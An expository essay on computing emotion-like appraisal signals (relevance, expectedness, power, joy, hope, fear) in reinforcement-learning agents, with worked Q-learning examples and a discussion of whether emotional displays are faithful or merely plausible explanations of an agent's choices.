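# Emotion-like appraisal signals as explanations of a learning agent's choices

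## Appraisal, reinforcement learning and two standards for an explanation

Appraisal theories of emotion hold that emotions arise when a creature evaluates whether an event matters, whether it was expected, how urgently it calls for a response and what the creature can do about it. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have combined the two for decades. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers that do so, most of which aim to make the agent learn better. A smaller group of researchers compute something like an emotion and show it to people as a face, a gesture or a sentence, hoping this will help them see what the agent is trying to achieve and why it acts as it does.

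Broekens and Chetouani (2021) argue for such displays in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*. They argue that a robot learning by reinforcement gives an ordinary user little idea of what it is trying to do, which is a problem when that user is also teaching it. Humans and other animals already signal their inner state through emotion, without language and even across species, and adults use an infant's expressions to judge how its learning is going. This is a position paper and does not test the idea. A test would have to check both whether a display makes sense to people and whether it is true of the agent.

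### Appraisal theory and the component process model

Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus founded modern appraisal theory in the 1960s, drawing together ideas that go back to Aristotle. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes appraisal as a process that assesses what the environment means for a creature's well-being, which includes its needs, attachments, values and current goals. An *appraisal variable* is one evaluation of an event against those goals. Theorists largely agree on the core variables, which are relevance to goals, help or hindrance to goals, certainty, who or what caused the event, and control. Some add expectedness, urgency and compatibility with norms.

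People can respond to the same event with different emotions. In *The Emotion Process*, Scherer and Moors (2019) describe overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about you at a party. When Scherer presented this case to more than 3,000 working adults, 42.8% said they would feel anger, 38.3% sadness, 23.8% contempt and 14.2% good humour, and many chose more than one. Appraisal theorists attribute these differences to how people evaluate the event. They hold that events and emotions are loosely linked, but that the same appraisals generally lead to the same emotion. Using emotion as an explanation depends on the second claim. If it holds, an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can infer what the person wanted.

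Lazarus distinguished a primary appraisal of what a situation implies for one's well-being from a secondary appraisal of one's ability to cope. On his account, fear accompanies an event that matters, conflicts with one's goals and is hard to cope with. Klaus Scherer's component process model divides appraisal more finely. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005), in *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion*, define an emotion as an episode in which several systems of the organism (thought, bodily arousal, readiness to act, expression, feeling) change together in response to an event that bears on its major concerns. These changes result from a series of checks on how relevant the event is, what it implies, how well the individual can cope, and how well the event fits the individual's own standards and those of the group.

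A woman is on her way to a job interview when her train stops between two stations. The stop is highly relevant because she needs the job, whereas it would barely matter to a passenger on a day out. It is unexpected because the line is usually punctual. Expectedness appears twice in the model, once as a quick check for novelty and again as a comparison with where she thought she would be by now. The stop is urgent because the interview starts in twenty minutes and waiting makes things worse. Control concerns whether people can influence the outcome at all. Sander and colleagues separate it from power, which is her own ability to change things. An engineer can clear the line and she cannot, though she can telephone the interviewer. Fit with norms covers both her own standard of punctuality and what others expect of a candidate. The emotion may change if any of these appraisals changes. For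 example, if she learned that the driver had stopped to finish a private call, her anxiety might well turn into anger.

In the model these checks run in parallel but reach their conclusions in a fixed order. Relevance comes first, to save effort on events that do not matter, and norms come last because judging them requires the fullest understanding of the event. Moors and colleagues report that other appraisal theorists find this fixed order too restrictive. They also report that Lazarus and Scherer disagree about how appraisals produce bodily and expressive changes. Lazarus holds that the appraisals combine into a pattern that determines the emotion, and the changes follow from the emotion, whereas Scherer holds that each appraisal acts on the body and face directly. A designer of an expressive robot could follow either theory, by computing one emotion and then displaying the matching expression,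 or by letting each appraisal move its own part of the face. Scherer (2009), in *Emotions are emergent processes*, recommends the model as a blueprint for artificial agents.

### A small agent that learns

Suppose a robot has to reach a charger. From a junction, it can get there in two moves through a short passage on the left or in four through a long corridor on the right. At every step the robot is in a *state*, here its location, and takes an *action*, such as turning left. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number the designer uses to define the task. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives 0. The robot is given its goal only through this reward. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

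Later rewards count for less than early ones. A *discount factor*, written γ, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent expects from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

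If the robot heads straight for the charger after its first turn, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

A new robot knows neither number. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, starts from guesses and corrects them after each move:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error), δ, is the gap between the value the agent had predicted and the sum of the reward and its new prediction. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent corrects in one update.

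Suppose that partway through training the robot has the right value for the long corridor, 7.29, and for the last step of the short passage, 10, but still values turning left at 6. It turns left and receives no reward. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, so turning left looks better than predicted. With α = 0.5, the value of turning left rises to 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5. On the next visit the TD error is 1.5, then 0.75, and it shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 9. An emotion that a designer derives from the TD error therefore fades with learning, while one derived from the action value persists. The same event can also give a different TD error under SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the value of the best one.

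### Preferring an action, and taking another

Before that left turn, the robot's action values were 7.29 for right and 6 for left, so it preferred right. A *preference* in this technical sense is the ordering of the available actions by which the agent chooses, and the gap between their action values, here 1.29, measures its strength. The word doesn't imply that the agent feels anything or that it is correct, and here left was the better route. One update raised the value of left to 7.5, above the 7.29 for right, and reversed the preference.

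The robot turned left because learning agents *explore*, which means they sometimes take actions they rate lower. An agent that always took the action it valued most would have kept turning right and never found its mistake. Under one common rule, the agent picks at random on a fixed share of occasions. If that share is one in ten and there are two actions, it takes the less valued one 5% of the time, however wide the gap in value. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds depend on the gap and on a "temperature" that sets how much the agent explores. At a temperature of 1 and a gap of 1.29, the robot would turn left about 22% of the time.

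The robot did not favour the short passage at the moment it turned left, though someone who saw the turn would naturally conclude that it did. Watching many turns helps because exploration averages out, but the preference of a robot that is still learning may change during that time. Even steady behaviour doesn't reveal the reason for the preference, since a robot rewarded for passing a window in the short passage would turn left as reliably as one heading for the charger.

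An *appraisal signal* is meant to fill this gap. It is a number that the agent's software computes to represent an appraisal variable, or an emotion built from several. The charger robot's action values provide some information about what matters to it, and its TD errors about what it expected. Designers differ a good deal on how to turn these into relevance, expectedness, urgency or control. The robot has no basis for appraising norms because it does not represent anyone's standards, and Moerland and colleagues found only a few systems with explicitly social appraisals.

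### Plausible and faithful explanations

During its exploratory left turn, the robot could show an eager face and display the sentence "I am going left because it is the quickest way to the charger." Left is in fact the quickest way, and the sentence fits what a bystander sees. But it is a false explanation of the robot's choice, because the robot rated left as the worse option and went that way because of a random draw.

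*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the usual terms for these two standards. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. The definitions were written for systems that process language, but they don't depend on language. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the robot's sentence, a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations produces convincing ones that are not guaranteed to match what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination when people act on it, as when a judge consults a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

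Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor its usefulness can show that it is faithful, meaning that it matches the system's reasoning. People cannot judge faithfulness, since if they understood the system they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight is a false claim about the system. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the system is right will have some of the same effect. Likewise, if a robot's expressions improved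 teamwork or helped people guess its next move, this would show that the expressions are useful and perhaps *legible*, meaning that observers can correctly infer from them what the robot is pursuing and what it will do. Showing that they are faithful requires evidence from inside the robot. This evidence is easier to get for small agents, because a researcher can look up the action values and compare them with the display.

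Because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, the two will always differ in some cases. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between tasks and between kinds of input. A robot's face might track its action values well at the junction and badly in the long corridor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded notion and requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, citing the finding that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers randomize the model's weights. The equivalent test for the robot would be to scramble its action values and see whether its face changes. If the face stayed the same, it would carry no information about those values.

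Some people defend plausibility in practice, if only because designers want robots that people enjoy working with. A smile meant only to be pleasant doesn't explain a robot's choice. It becomes a problem when a viewer takes it as a reason for that choice. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

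### Read-out signals and driving signals

The same number can play different roles in an agent. Suppose the charger robot's software computes a "curiosity" of 2 for the short passage because the robot has seldom been there. If the designer only wires this number to a lamp, the lamp glows, the TD error stays at 3, and the value of turning left becomes 7.5. If the designer instead adds it to the reward, the TD error is 5 and the value becomes 8.5. In the first case curiosity is a *read-out signal*, which the software computes for display and has no effect on what the agent does. In the second it is a *driving signal*, which feeds back into reward, learning or choice.

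Moerland and colleagues sort the literature in a similar way. In the systems they reviewed, emotions can add to the reward, form part of the state, adjust settings such as the learning rate, or influence the choice of action. The social robot Maggie, for example, had being "afraid" as part of its state and learned separate action values for it. In action selection, high frustration might switch the agent to a different set of values. Systems whose emotions do none of these things are classed as "epiphenomenon". They advise engineers that this kind of emotion is enough if the purpose is to make the agent's state visible or to win people's empathy.

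The distinction matters a great deal for faithfulness. In the component process model, appraisals prepare the organism to act, and in everyday speech we also say that a person backs away *because* she is afraid. A viewer who understands emotion this way will assume that the fear on a robot's face influences its behaviour, even when the face only displays a read-out signal. The explanation "the robot turned back because it was afraid" is then literally false, although the number behind the fear may track something that did turn the robot back, such as a low action value. If the signal drives behaviour, the explanation can be literally true, and removing the signal should change the behaviour. The signal's label may still mislead, because a bonus for rarely visited places causes the robot's left turns whether the designer calls it curiosity, boredom or hope.

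A read-out signal needs to be tested for faithfulness even though it comes straight from the agent's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a model's makers describe it as inherently interpretable, the description is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation. The robot's lamp may show the value 2 correctly, but the person watching may still take it to mean that curiosity sent the robot left.

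## Computing relevance, expectation, urgency and control inside an agent

Nearly every formula for an appraisal signal starts from one of several quantities inside the learning agent. The agent stores action values, computes a TD error after each move, and can count its visits to each state. Some agents also learn a *model*, an estimate of the state that will follow each action, and use it to plan a route.

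*A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) is one of the broadest attempts. They build appraisal into Soar, a general program for modelling thought that matches rules against a short-term memory and carries out one operation at a time. They use Scherer's list of appraisals mainly because it has 16 dimensions by their count, where most theories have six to eight, so they are less likely to miss something important. They argue that an agent needs these evaluations anyway, because it has to work out which stimulus is relevant before it can attend to the right one, and compare events with its predictions in order to understand them.

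Other researchers use fewer variables and simpler formulas, but they disagree about what the formulas should be. Moerland and colleagues compared six systems and found that the same word often stood for very different calculations. They consider translating such concepts into mathematics that everyone accepts a fundamental challenge for the field.

### Relevance and conduciveness

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted four appraisal dimensions, which were novelty, relevance, valence and control. Their relevance depends on how far the agent is from its goal:

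relevance(s) = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the estimated number of steps from state s to the goal. Relevance rises as the charger robot nears the goal, from 1/3 at the junction, two steps away, to 1/2 in the short passage and 1 at the charger. Marinier and Laird also used distance in their 2008 system.

Distance is a poor measure of relevance for setbacks. If someone locks the short passage, the robot has to go the long way round. Its estimated distance rises from two steps to four, and relevance falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If someone locks the corridor too, relevance falls to almost nothing. In appraisal theory both events are highly relevant, just as the stopped train was to the woman on her way to an interview.

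Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the TD error instead. They multiply it by the learning rate, which gives the amount by which the agent corrects its estimate. The size of this correction gives relevance, and its sign and size together give *conduciveness*, which is how far an event helps or hinders the goal:

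relevance ∝ |α · δ|

conduciveness = 0.5 + 0.5 · (α · δ), with α · δ limited to the range from −1 to 1

Conduciveness is 1 when an outcome is much better than expected, 0.5 when it is as expected, and 0 when it is much worse. On the robot's first left turn, the TD error was 3 and the learning rate was 0.5, so the correction was 1.5 and conduciveness reached its maximum of 1. The correction fell to 0.75 on the second visit and 0.375 on the third, which lowered conduciveness to 0.875 and then to about 0.69. Other researchers derive joy and distress from the same TD error.

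This version handles the locked passage well, because finding it locked produces a large negative TD error. It handles expected events poorly. Once the robot has learned the route perfectly, reaching the charger produces a TD error of zero, so arriving has zero relevance even though it is the goal of the task. Relevance also depends on an engineering setting, since halving the learning rate halves the relevance of every event. The number measures how much an event changed the agent's estimates, which is only part of what psychologists mean by relevance.

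In some systems, relevance and goal congruence are hardly separate. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives six appraisals to agents that move around a grid. Relevance falls as the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal increases, and "goal congruence" falls as the straight-line distance increases. Both formulas measure how close the goal is, although psychologists distinguish whether an event matters from whether it helps.

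### Novelty and expectation

Some formulas for novelty depend on the agent's past visits to a state. In the comparison by Moerland and colleagues, Sequeira's novelty is high when the agent has seldom visited the state, and Marinier and Laird's suddenness is high when its last visit was long ago. One formula of the second kind is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the last visit. It gives 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

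A familiar place can still be a surprise, so other formulas concern events. Zhang and colleagues define suddenness by how rarely a state has followed a particular action:

suddenness = 1 − (times that action a in state s led to s′) / (times the agent took a in s)

Suppose the robot has turned left ten times and found the door to the passage shut once. The suddenness of the shut door is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, however often the robot has seen that door from elsewhere. This is closer to expectedness in the psychological sense, but a rare event always counts as sudden. If the door is shut on one day in ten, it will score 0.9 on each of those days, even after the robot has estimated the odds correctly for years. Another measure avoids this by comparing the robot's model before and after the event. Once the model has settled, another shut door barely changes it, so the measure falls towards zero.

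Marinier and colleagues split expectation into two parts, *outcome probability* and *discrepancy from expectation*. In their example, a person faces two lights and turns off whichever one comes on by pressing the button beside it. The outcome probability is how likely the person thinks it is that the light will go off. After several normal trials the experimenter disconnects the buttons, and the light stays on. The discrepancy is the mismatch between this result and the prediction. Surprise requires both a large discrepancy and a confident prediction, so it decreases after a few more presses, when the person no longer expects the button to work. The emotion also depends on whom the person blames. Someone who thinks they broke the button may feel shame, and someone who suspects the experimenter may feel anger.

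Prasad computes "certainty" and "novelty" from something else entirely, which is how the agent's probabilities are spread over its own actions:

certainty = 1 / (1 + H)

novelty = K / (1 + K)

H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the agent is sure to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the action probabilities are from being equal. Certainty and novelty therefore both rise as the agent becomes more decisive. If the charger robot is equally likely to turn left or right, certainty is 0.59 and novelty is 0. If it turns left 99% of the time after long training, certainty is 0.95 and novelty is 0.62. So novelty is higher for a robot that has crossed the junction a thousand times than for one that has just arrived. Prasad accurately describes the number as how far a decision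 departs from indifference, but that isn't what people mean by novelty.

### Control and power

The component process model separates control from an individual's own power, but Moerland and colleagues combine the two in one column of their comparison. The formulas in that column have little in common. In Marinier and Laird's system, control is high when there are no obstacles. In another system, it is high when a state of higher value is close by, and in a third, when the agent has succeeded more often than it has failed.

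Sequeira's control signal is high when the agent has visited a state many times. Novelty uses the same visit count in the opposite direction, so one signal must fall whenever the other rises. In people, the two can vary independently. For example, a commuter whose train breaks down every week is familiar with the delay but still can't do anything about it.

Zhang and colleagues compute power from the action values in the state that the agent has just entered:

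power ∝ (average action value) − (lowest action value)

An agent has power in this sense if its choice makes a difference. Power is zero when only one action is available or when all the actions have equal value. At the junction, where right is worth 7.29 and left 6, power is 6.645 − 6 = 0.645. With two actions, the formula always gives half the gap between their values, so power here is half the strength of the robot's preference.

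The formula can overstate or understate an agent's ability to cope. Adding a third option of driving into a wall, worth −20, raises the robot's power from 0.645 to about 17.8, although the robot has gained no useful ability. An agent whose choices are all terrible can also score highly if some are worse than others. But a robot with two equally good ways of reaching its charger has a power of zero. Power measures how much an agent can lose by choosing badly, which often goes along with being able to cope but isn't the same.

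Prasad bases "coping potential" on what the agent can see:

coping potential = 1 − (threats in view) / (threats in total)

A high coping potential means that most of the dangers are out of sight. Because the view moves with the agent, the agent can raise its coping potential by turning away from a pool of lava, even though it is no better at dealing with lava.

### Urgency

None of these systems appears to compute urgency directly. Moerland and colleagues don't include it in their list of frequently investigated appraisals or in the variables they name for Marinier and Laird, and it isn't one of Sequeira's four dimensions or Prasad's six. Zhang and colleagues write that urgency is difficult to represent in a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task. They don't explain why, but part of the reason is probably that the world in such a process changes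 only when the agent acts, so no time passes while it is deciding.

One could still measure what the agent would lose by waiting. The following is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers:

cost of waiting = best action value now − γ · (expected best action value one step later)

Suppose the best action is worth 7 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the same opportunity will still be there one step later, the agent loses 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7 by waiting. If the opportunity disappears and nothing of value replaces it, the agent loses the full 7. If there is an even chance that it disappears, the expected loss is 7 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.85.

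The 0.7 comes entirely from discounting. It would be 7 for an action worth 70, even if the agent had unlimited time, so a designer would have to remove the effect of discounting to avoid confusing large stakes with urgent ones. The agent would also need either a waiting action whose value it had learned or a model of what happens if it does nothing, and many simple agents have neither.

### Comparing the signals with people's judgements

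Zhang and colleagues tested their four formulas against people's judgements of emotion. They wrote eleven short stories about people using technology, each meant to evoke one emotion. In the fear story, Tom is taking an online English exam, his last chance that year to apply to his dream university, when the page freezes. He is bad with computers and the timer is still running. Online participants read such stories and rated how strongly the main character would feel each emotion.

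The researchers then turned each story into a small Markov decision process and trained a Q-learning agent on it. In the fear task, the agent's only action usually leads to the goal, but occasionally it leads to a problem state, from which the agent can only move to an error with a negative reward. When the agent enters the problem state, suddenness is 0.8, relevance 1, conduciveness 0 and power 0. A classifier converted these four numbers into emotions. The researchers trained it on artificial data generated from Scherer's published table of emotions and their appraisals.

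In the first experiment, 42 people rated seven stories, and the model accounted for 65% of the variation in their average ratings. Participants mostly separated good emotions from bad ones and gave fear, sadness and shame similar scores in all three unhappy stories. In the second experiment, 30 new participants had to match each emotion to one story, and the figure rose to 92%. A third experiment used four exam stories that differed only in suddenness and power and were meant to evoke anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. The model accounted for 29% of the variation when people rated freely and 62% when they had to match emotions to stories.

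These results are respectable for four simple formulas, but they are weaker evidence about the formulas than they look. Scherer's table guided the writing of the stories and supplied the classifier's training data, and the researchers built each task by hand to fit its story. A good match therefore shows that people share the theory's associations between situations and emotions, and that the formulas can produce the right pattern when someone designs the right task. The design mattered a great deal for the happiness story, which is about a farmer whose automated irrigation system has made life easier. An agent that had fully learned a stable task would have almost no TD error and so no sign of happiness. But the researchers raised the rewards during the last five training trials to represent the farmer's better life, which left the agent with a positive error.

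The model's own numbers for the negative stories also show what it cannot distinguish:

| Intended emotion | Suddenness | Relevance | Conduciveness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Despair | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anxiety | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irritation | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Rage | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The computed signals for fear and despair are practically identical, and so are those for sadness and anxiety. No experiment revealed this because fear and sadness were in one set of stories and despair and anxiety in another. Fear and despair match because only four appraisals are used, and Scherer's table gives both emotions the same entries on these four. The table gives sadness and anxiety different levels of relevance and power, but the computed signals do not preserve this difference.

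The participants were judging fictional characters, so the experiments do not test whether an appraisal signal helps people understand an agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stories lack the authenticity of real experience. They planned to study actual interactions next and to predict emotions throughout a task instead of at one chosen moment. Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues presented the next version of the work in *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper for CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction.

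### Turning the signals into rewards

All the signals so far could be read-out signals. The usual way to turn one into a driving signal is to add it to the reward:

new reward = task reward + w₁ · novelty + w₂ · relevance + w₃ · valence + w₄ · control

Sequeira and colleagues did roughly this in 2011, using their four appraisals as components of the reward and searching for the weights that worked best. Used this way, an appraisal signal can compensate for poor senses. An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings may be unable to tell two situations apart, but a count of past visits carries information about its history that its senses do not. Their *Learning by Appraising* (2014) concludes that emotion offers clues for designing general-purpose rewards that help agents overcome such limits.

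The weights matter because a driving signal can change what the agent pursues. Suppose the charger robot receives three times its relevance as extra reward on every step, and its task ends when it reaches the charger. Entering the charger from the last square is worth 10 + 3 × 1 = 13. Staying on that square earns 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 15. The robot therefore does better by waiting outside the charger, although an observer who saw "high relevance" on its display would reasonably expect it to go in.

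The designers of these systems chose the appraisals. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked which signals would be useful if nobody chose them in advance. They used genetic programming to evolve reward formulas. Each agent in a population had its own formula, built from quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the value of an action and the estimated distance to a goal. The agents hunted prey in small grid worlds, and the researchers scored them by how much they caught. The best formulas survived, and the rest changed through random mutation and by exchanging parts.

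Five useful signals emerged:

- *Fitness* estimates the task reward for an action.
- *Value* estimates its long-term worth.
- *Advantage* compares an action with the best one available. For the charger robot's exploratory left turn it would have been 6 − 7.29 = −1.29.
- *Predictability* is the probability of reaching a particular state after an action.
- *Novelty* reflects how new a state is, with a negative sign.

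The researchers then tried weighted sums of these five signals in larger environments based on the game Pac-Man. The signals guided the agents better than the task reward alone. Finally, the researchers compared the five signals with the main dimensions of appraisal theory, including novelty, pleasantness, motivation and coping, and reported "interesting correspondences".

The study is some evidence that appraisals are useful to an agent with limited senses, since selection depended only on how much prey the agents caught. The psychological interpretation is less certain, because the winning formulas could only combine standard reinforcement learning quantities, and the researchers matched them to appraisals only afterwards. Predictability has an obvious counterpart in expectedness, but it is harder to say whether advantage corresponds to pleasantness, coping or neither.

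### What happens when an appraisal signal drives behaviour

In the largest experiment with driving signals of this kind, from July 2026, Prasad used 1,375 training runs to produce behaviour resembling seven psychological disorders. The agents learn by proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how well things are going. Only the critic receives the six appraisals directly.

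Only two of the seven disorders work through an appraisal. For "anxiety", Prasad subtracts a penalty from the reward when coping potential is low, and for "mania" when it is high:

anxiety: new reward = reward − w · (1 − coping potential)

mania: new reward = reward − w · coping potential

The main test of anxiety uses a grid with two goals at equal distances. The more valuable goal lies behind a corridor lined with lava, while the other is worth 15% as much but has an open approach. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. As the weight w rose through four levels, that share fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Agents trained with the mania penalty instead stayed close to danger. On a grid with a narrow gap in the lava, 26% of their episodes ended in death at the third level and 70% at the fourth. The same penalty caused no deaths on the two-goal grid at any level.

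Giving the critic the appraisals without changing the reward produced no disorder. These agents chose the risky goal 53% of the time, compared with 60% when random numbers replaced the appraisals. They are the natural baseline for the anxiety results, though Prasad treats them as equivalent to ordinary agents. At the lowest anxiety level, agents chose the risky goal 43% of the time, plus or minus 18 points, which is hard to distinguish from 53%, but the effect is clear at the higher levels.

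Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would produce the avoidance. He kept the weight at its highest level and corrupted only the number used in the penalty, by shuffling it between situations, replacing it with noise or substituting a different appraisal. Avoidance largely disappeared in all three cases. Agents with the intact signal stayed 6.64 squares from the lava on average, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for those with corrupted signals. So the avoidance depends on a number that tracks visible danger. This doesn't show that "coping potential" is the right name for that number, since the agent learned to avoid having lava in view, and the formula contains nothing about its ability to cope.

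Prasad's first attempt to model obsessive checking shows that an appraisal's name can mislead a designer. Penalizing low certainty made the agent check less, because certainty in this system means decisiveness, and the agent could increase it by committing to an action without finding anything out. Prasad then dropped the appraisal and gave the agent a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, which shrank with each return, and this produced checking. The other four disorders are also modeled without the appraisals. For example, "depression" is a penalty for moving, and "addiction" is a bonus for standing on a particular tile. Both appeared again in a three-dimensional environment with agents that had no appraisals. Prasad describes all seven as computational analogies and notes that no one has validated the labels against human or animal data.

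The most interesting result for explanation came from removing the penalties. Mania ended after the agents trained for a while without its penalty. Anxious agents mostly kept avoiding the lava, choosing the risky goal only 20% of the time on average in a small test of five runs. They never went near enough to learn that the route was now worth taking. When Prasad temporarily penalized the safe route instead, the figure rose to 93% and stayed there after that penalty ended. Once its own penalty is removed, an anxious agent may still have low coping potential whenever lava comes into view, and a display could show this accurately. But the signal no longer affects the agent's reward, and the actor never received it. "It avoids the lava because it feels unable to cope" would therefore be a false explanation of the agent's present choice. A faithful explanation would have to refer to its training,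 when low coping potential reduced its reward.

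## Joy, distress, hope and fear derived from prediction errors

Joost Broekens and his co-workers take a shorter route from learning to emotion. They skip the appraisal variables and treat the TD error itself as the emotion. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions, in animals as well as machines, are manifestations of TD errors. Joy is a positive error, which means that things have just turned out better than predicted, and distress is a negative one:

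joy = δ, when δ > 0

distress = δ, when δ < 0

Hope is the anticipation of a positive prediction error, and fear is the anticipation of a negative one. Broekens illustrates fear with his six-year-old son, who climbs rocks without any fear. In a second, objectively safer scene, the boy looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds on to him, and she is afraid. She can imagine him falling, and on this theory the imagined fall produces a negative error in her brain much as a real one would. The boy isn't afraid because he doesn't anticipate a fall. The theory also implies that people don't fear a bad outcome they have already fully taken into account, because imagining it requires no further adjustment.

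Broekens defines an emotion narrowly, as a reaction to an event that feels good or bad, provides feedback, and reflects a coming change in behaviour. It must also have a basis in bodily sensations without being one, which excludes pain. The definition also excludes surprise, which is neither good nor bad in itself, and moods, which are not reactions to particular events. In this theory, the mother tightens her grip because of the anticipated error, and fear is how she experiences that error, not the cause of her action.

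### One learning run

An earlier version of the theory defined hope and fear more simply. Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, used these formulas:

joy or distress = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) · (1 − P)

hope or fear = V(s)

V(s) is the *state value*, the total future reward the agent expects from state s. A positive state value counts as hope and a negative one as fear. P is the probability of the move that just happened, so the factor 1 − P makes the emotion signal stronger when the outcome was unlikely. Broekens's later definition of joy and the example below both omit this factor.

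Suppose a new charger robot has only one route, from the junction through the short passage to the charger. All its values start at zero. The reward is 10, the discount factor 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, as before. After many trips, someone unplugs the charger and the reward falls to zero.

| Trip | Hope at the junction | Joy or distress on entering the passage | Joy or distress at the charger |
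|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| Fully trained | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| First trip after unplugging | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Second | 9 | −4.5 | −5 |
| Third | 6.75 | −4.5 | −2.5 |

On the first trip the robot predicts no reward, so reaching the charger gives a TD error of 10, the most intense joy of the whole run. That error raises the value of the last step to 5. On the second trip the same reward is only 5 better than predicted, so joy at the charger halves. Entering the passage now also produces joy, because it leads to something the robot has learned to value. By the third trip, joy is greater at the entrance than at the charger. Both errors then shrink towards zero. Because joy measures prediction error, the trained robot collects its 10 points without any joy. Hope grows over the same period, from 0 to 9.

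When the charger stops working, the robot sets out with full hope and ends with a distress of −10. Distress then fades at the charger and spreads back to the entrance, as joy did, while hope declines. The robot never becomes afraid in the 2014 sense, because a task without negative rewards produces no negative values. If the charger instead gave a shock worth −10, the value of the passage would fall from zero to −5, then −7.5, and these negative values would count as fear. Once the shocks stopped, further trips would bring the value back towards zero. Like Prasad's anxious agents, a robot that was free to stay away might never find out that the shocks had stopped.

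### From state values to anticipated errors

Suppose the charger works on 70% of visits and gives nothing on the others. The robot learns that the last step is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. By the 2014 definition, its hope in the passage is 7 and it has no fear. Its hope would be the same if the charger always gave 7.

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rejected the earlier definition for this reason. A state value is an average over good and bad futures, whereas people hope for and fear particular events. Moerland and his co-authors turned to the belief-desire theory of the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, in which the intensity of an emotion is the product of how likely a state of affairs is and how desirable it is. Joy and distress concern what is certain, while hope and fear concern what is still uncertain. In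 a learning agent, this gives:

change(s′) = rewards on the way to s′ + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s)

hope(s) = the highest positive value of P(s′) · change(s′)

fear(s) = the lowest negative value of P(s′) · change(s′)

Here s′ is a possible future state, d is the number of steps to it, and P(s′) is the probability of reaching it, which depends on the environment and the agent's policy. Hope is zero if no future state gives a positive product, and fear is zero if none gives a negative product. For the unreliable charger, hope is 0.7 × (10 − 7) = 2.1 and fear is 0.3 × (0 − 7) = −2.1. For the charger that always gives 7, both are zero.

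The calculation also identifies the future state that the emotion is about. With this *attribution*, a display could show that the robot fears finding a dead charger. Moerland and colleagues argue that people will understand a robot's hope and fear only if the robot can explain which event it anticipates. A state value can't identify that event because it merges the possible futures into one number.

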